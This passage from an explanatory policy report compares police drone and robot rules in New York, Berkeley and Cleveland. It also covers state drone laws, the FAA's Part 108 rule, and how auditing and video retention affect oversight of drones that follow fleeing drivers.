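Departments also decide how to label each video. After the Chula Vista ruling, LCW, a law firm that represents public agencies, advised police to mark videos that could involve law enforcement, even those not in an investigation file. That is reasonable if the labels are accurate, but a family that has not seen a video can't easily tell whether its label is wrong, so a judge or an independent auditor should be able to check.

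## What written policies and laws require

The time the family in that example would have to request the video depends on the police department's use policy, its written rules on when and how officers may use a technology. These policies vary a lot. NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) sets New York's rules for drones, and a separate policy covers the department's tactical robots, including its robot dog. Both versions date from 4 February 2026. In Ohio, Cleveland Division of Police's *Division Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2025) is an order that took effect on 11 July 2025. Berkeley's rules are only a draft. The city manager, Buddenhagen (2026), put them to the council in March in *Public Safety Technology*, along with a contract for the drones.

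| | New York, drones | New York, tactical robots | Berkeley, drones (draft) | Cleveland, drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the use | An executive in the technical unit, except in emergencies | A supervisor from the emergency or technical unit | Any authorised operator | The officer in charge for listed uses, a commander or the chief for others |
| Following people who flee | Allowed, with tracking software | Not a listed use | Allowed, on foot or by car | Allowed |
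| Stop rule | None | None | None | None, but police must document time spent monitoring a person |
| Force | No immobilising people or vehicles | No weapons, no immobilising | No weapons, lethal or not | No weapon systems |
| Routine video | Kept 39 months | Not recorded | Deleted within 60 days | Images of uninvolved people deleted within 30 days |
| What police publish | Quarterly disclosures | No regular reports in the policy | Flight log, typically within an hour | Flight map within 48 hours, quarterly reports |
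| Who checks | Police supervisors and the city's inspector general | The same | A police department office, every two years | Police, who report to a civilian commission |

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act requires police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology and take public comments on it, but doesn't give the council a vote on the purchase. A 2025 amendment, Local Law 56, led the department to write its robot policy. Before that, a policy on cameras covered the robot dog.

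### Who may launch, and for what

Berkeley's draft gives pilots the most freedom. Its 13 permitted uses include answering calls for service "to verify the nature of the incident". That could cover almost any call, so the list hardly limits drone use. Police may also search for fleeing suspects and track fleeing vehicles from a safe distance. The draft sets no minimum offence for either, so a pilot could follow a driver who sped away from a stop over an expired registration.

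Cleveland's drone order requires officers to consider alternatives before launching. It lists "fleeing suspects" among situations that present an imminent risk to officers or the public. An officer could take this to mean that police may follow only dangerous suspects, or that everyone who flees is dangerous. The order is also written for a crew at the scene, including an observer who must keep the drone in sight, so a drone could follow a car for only a mile or so.

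New York's police drones fly from station houses to robberies, searches for missing people, gunshot alerts and other urgent calls. The Chief of Department, the highest uniformed officer, decides on uses that the policy did not foresee. Police may not use drones for traffic enforcement. Tracking software may follow a person or vehicle, under the pilot's supervision, if the drone is "assisting in a vehicular or foot pursuit". An earlier draft of the policy said that the drones did not use artificial intelligence. The department removed that statement after members of the public pointed out that the term has no standard definition.

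Taken literally, the wording on pursuits seems to end permission to use tracking software when the patrol cars drop back and remote following begins, because the drone no longer has a pursuit to assist. The department probably didn't intend this, and a pilot could still steer the camera by hand. But the policy treats the drone as an aid to a chase and doesn't settle what it may do when it replaces the chase.

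The cities also have different rules for flying drones over crowds. New York allows police to monitor congestion at large events. Berkeley would allow a flight over a gathering in response to active crime, but not random surveillance of a protest. Cleveland bans surveillance of demonstrations, but a commander can approve a flight over a crowd when there is probable cause to suspect a crime or when public safety is in danger.

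### No rule for calling off the drone

Pursuit policies cover both when to start a chase and when to end it. The New York, Berkeley and Cleveland drone policies cover only when to start. They don't specify what a pilot should do if a driver notices the drone and speeds up, if the software may have started following a different car, or if no supervisor answers the radio.

Three cities are a small sample, and others may have rules on when to stop following someone. Michel Moore described one for Los Angeles's helicopters, which pull away if the driver keeps running red lights. Cleveland comes closest of the three, requiring its drone coordinator to maintain procedures for criminal investigations, "including documentation of time spent monitoring a subject". This doesn't make anyone stop, but it creates a record of the time spent that a supervisor could question. Berkeley's draft instead allows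 following to continue from the air, by letting patrol cars end a chase "while maintaining visual contact".

The privacy clauses limit what police may record with a drone. In Berkeley, a pilot without a warrant or an emergency may not intentionally record a home, a yard or another place where people reasonably expect privacy. If a man runs into a backyard, the pilot would have to turn the camera away unless the case counts as an emergency. Cleveland's version requires a warrant and lists no exception for emergencies. These clauses don't protect bystanders from being hit by a fleeing car.

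A privacy rule can make it more dangerous to follow a driver by drone. Cleveland's police need a search warrant before they fly in "blackout mode", with the drone's lights off. This sensibly protects people from covert surveillance, but a lit drone is easier to notice at night, and following a driver remotely is probably safest when the driver doesn't notice. Cleveland could make an exception for fleeing vehicles, if federal rules on night flying allow it, and require police to report each use.

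The gap probably exists because drone policies come largely from surveillance laws, which cover what police record and who sees it, while chase policies were written in response to crashes. Remote following raises both privacy and safety problems, but neither kind of policy was written with it in mind.

### The Policing Project's pursuit law

The Policing Project's model statute has the kind of rule on when to stop that drone policies lack, but the rule covers only chases. Officers and their supervisor would have to keep reassessing a chase and end it as soon as a reasonable officer would see that continuing was riskier than letting the suspect go. Officers would also have to judge the threat a suspect poses by what he did before the chase began, much as PERF recommends.

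The consequences for breaking these rules are unusually strong. The officer, the department or both would be liable for injuries and damage from an unauthorised chase. Under such a law, Philip Lewis's parents would have had to prove only that the chase broke the rules and caused their son's death, not that the deputy meant to harm anyone. An officer who learned of a colleague's unauthorised chase would have to report it within 24 hours. Departments would also have to certify each year that they had complied, or lose state police funding.

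None of this covers following by drone, which falls outside the statute's definition of a pursuit. The only mention of drones is in a comment suggesting that state officials consider guidance on them, along with helicopters, GPS tags and plate readers.

Under an optional clause, when a driver ignores a signal to stop and the officer decides not to chase, the department would report the offence, the reason for not chasing, any alternative that officers used, and the outcome. The state would then learn about many cases of remote following and about drivers whom police let go. It needs this information to tell whether drones replace chases. Policing Project staff made the clause optional because collecting the data could be a lot of work.

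Even then, the state would not receive a report when a drone followed a driver from a 911 call and no officer signalled the driver to stop. A legislature could solve both problems by defining remote following separately and making whoever controls the drone subject to the duties to stop and to report.

### Bans on force

Berkeley's draft prohibits "weapons of any kind, including lethal or non-lethal munitions", which would rule out drones armed with Tasers or pepper spray. New York's drone policy bars police from using a drone to immobilise a suspect or vehicle. That also rules out Tasers, but it is less clear whether it covers pepper spray meant to drive someone out of a room.

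New York's robot policy has both kinds of rule and also excludes "offensive or enforcement actions". It would rule out Dallas police's use of explosives in 2016. It might also rule out cornering an armed man with a robot dog, as Massachusetts police did in Hyannis, if cornering counts as immobilising. None of the four documents clearly prohibits using a magnet to take a knife from a man's hand, as Sacramento County deputies did, because a magnet isn't a weapon and taking the knife doesn't immobilise him.

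The NYPD doesn't record video or sound from its tactical robots, although some can record. This protects the privacy of people whose homes the robots enter, but it also means that if a robot injures someone, there is no recording from the robot of what happened. The department could resolve this by recording only once the robot meets a person, and deleting the recording if nobody gets hurt or arrested.

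### State laws

California's AB 481 covers uncrewed ground vehicles as well as drones. A council must weigh benefits against costs and find that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians equally safe. Police must also have a complaint process and report on the equipment every year.

The Berkeley Police Accountability Board argued in a draft letter that the police had not built a record to support that finding. It wanted figures on how often officers had needed an aerial view, how long they had waited for other agencies' aircraft, and how often officers got hurt. If the council approved the drones anyway, the board wanted police to compare the use of force on similar calls with and without a drone.

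The Berkeley City Council's *Annotated Agenda* (2026) for 7 May included the drone policy and a contract with Flock Safety worth up to $750,000. The council voted 5–4 to extend Flock's contract for fixed plate readers but left out the drones (Local News Matters, 2026). It sent the drones to a formal bidding process, in consultation with the board, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026). The law therefore gave opponents several months and a public vote, which they would not have had under New York's POST Act.

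Ohio's House Bill 251 took effect on 6 October 2026. Earlier law required warrants for some surveillance from crewed aircraft but did not specifically address drones, according to McGowan's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions*. *Section 4561.61* (2026) of the Ohio Revised Code requires police to get a warrant before flying a drone into a house or other place, or using one to look inside, if they would need a warrant to search it in person. Courts generally can't use evidence obtained in violation of this rule, according to Marcy's *H.B. 251 Bill Analysis* (2026).

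The state senate committee that handled the bill widened the exceptions. Marcy lists three additions:

- Police may act without a warrant if someone is about to destroy evidence.
- They may collect information from a public area if they reasonably suspect criminal activity there.
- They may assess threats before a large event where they expect a risk to public safety.

A driver who refuses to stop will nearly always give police reasonable suspicion, so the law does little to limit remote following on public streets. It matters more when the driver parks and runs indoors. Excluding evidence also helps only people facing charges. If a drone follows the wrong family home and films through their windows, they have no trial from which to exclude the video.

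Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4561.63* (2026) bars police from using a drone "armed with any lethal weapon". North Dakota has had a similar ban since 2015. Neither covers a ground robot with explosives, and both leave room to argue that Tasers and pepper spray are not lethal weapons. Axon and the school drone companies want to arm drones with those weapons, while hardly anyone in American policing is proposing to buy the lethally armed drones that these laws ban.

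Other states regulate different parts of a drone programme. Minnesota has a seven-day limit on keeping most video, and Nevada has a warrant rule for private property. A department in a state with none of these laws may have to follow only the Constitution, its own policy and the FAA's flight rules.

### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

The FAA is close to replacing many individual waivers with a general rule. The proposed rule, Part 108, would allow certain low-altitude flights beyond the pilot's sight. It covers public safety as well as deliveries, farming and surveying, according to NBAA (2025), a business aviation trade group. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) describes the aim as routine flights nationwide instead of case-by-case permission.

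On 10 July 2026 the FAA sent the final version of its Part 108 drone rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. The rule's contents were not yet public, so the conditions for police may differ from those in the proposal (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Congress set a deadline of 7 December (Gayed, 2026, *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule*), and the rule was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

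If police no longer need waivers, the FAA's waiver list will no longer be a useful guide to how many departments might run DFR programmes. In a city without a surveillance law, the list may also be the first public sign that police plan to start a programme. The change would not remove any limit on following people, because the waivers cover air safety. A pilot who keeps a drone clear of other aircraft and bystanders can meet the FAA's conditions even while following a frightened driver who is speeding.

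British police forces share a risk model that their national council developed with the aviation regulator, whereas each American agency applies for its own permission. Since April 2025 the British regulator has assessed riskier drone flights using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. The operator scores the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the combined score determines how much evidence of safety the operator must provide.

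A shared model saves forces from repeating the same work, but a mistake in it could affect all of them. Like the American approach, it covers aviation risk, not the danger from a fleeing driver. Britain could adopt a stop rule more easily because one national council could recommend it to every force. In the United States, this would take state laws or thousands of separate decisions by police departments.

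### Do police follow the rules?

Most of the evidence comes from single incidents and departments' own reports. Cleveland's Community Police Commission, a civilian body with the final say over police policies, approved a drone policy on 20 November 2024. According to Cleveland Scene, commissioners had removed language that would have let police watch large gatherings. The policy still needed approval from the US Department of Justice because the city was under a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement to reform its police.

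Four days after the vote, police flew a drone over a protest outside the county executive's house. Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland police violate drone policy to monitor protestors* reported that a sergeant confirmed the flight. A spokesman first said police had followed the policy, but he was citing an old draft. Within a week the chief agreed to ground the drones until the policy had final approval, according to the Cleveland Community Police Commission's *CDP Agrees To Suspend Drone Usage* (2024).

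City officials had objected to the limits on watching crowds, according to Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland police commission approves updated drone policy*, and the commission later had to vote on a second version. The order that took effect in July 2025 still bans surveillance of demonstrations. Cleveland's rules held up because an outside body could refuse to approve the policy and because people noticed the breach. A driver followed for too long by a drone 300 feet up may never know, and so would not complain.

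Departments' own audits may not find unauthorised flights. Shaker Heights, a Cleveland suburb, requires a yearly audit of its drones. The *2025 Annual Audit Report for sUAS* (Kohanski, 2026), written by a police commander to his chief, records 69 calls on which officers asked for a drone in 2025. The drones helped catch suspects in six and helped find or document evidence in four. The audit's stated purpose is to document "authorized flight missions", so it isn't designed to find unauthorised ones.

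Outsiders can check some drone flights if police publish enough about them. WIRED's journalists could compare Chula Vista's flights with calls because the city publishes details of each flight. Cleveland's map would allow a similar check. Cleveland's order also requires a report on how each flight met the Fourth Amendment's requirements, with a copy to the commission. These reports would be a good place to record whether a fleeing driver sped up and who decided to keep following him.

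Penalties for violations also vary. New York police officers can face discipline, and possibly prosecution, for misusing a drone. Under Berkeley's draft, only intentional violations may lead to discipline. The city's accountability board wanted mandatory retraining and the power to withdraw a pilot's authorisation after repeated violations. Flock agreed to pay penalties for data breaches and unauthorised disclosures. A city could ask a drone supplier to agree to similar penalties if its tracking software follows the wrong car without warning the pilot, since the supplier can do the most to prevent this error.

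Deleting video quickly makes audits harder. Berkeley's draft requires an audit every two years but has police delete routine video after 60 days, so the auditor would have routine video from only about 8 percent of the period. The board wanted audits every three months but deletion after seven days, which also leaves about 8 percent. Police would keep video longer if it had value as evidence, so the auditor could still watch most flights that ended in an arrest. The missing video would be from flights in which a drone followed someone and nothing came of it, and those flights are the most likely to show needless following.

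New York City's 39-month retention period would give an auditor plenty of video. It is also longer than the state's three-year deadline for federal civil rights suits, so a family that police stopped by mistake could still get the recording. But it means the city keeps images of many uninvolved people for more than three years. A department that deletes routine video quickly and keeps only video of stops for longer could still give an auditor something to check by having a computer pick one flight in 20 at random and locking those recordings so that only the auditor can watch them.
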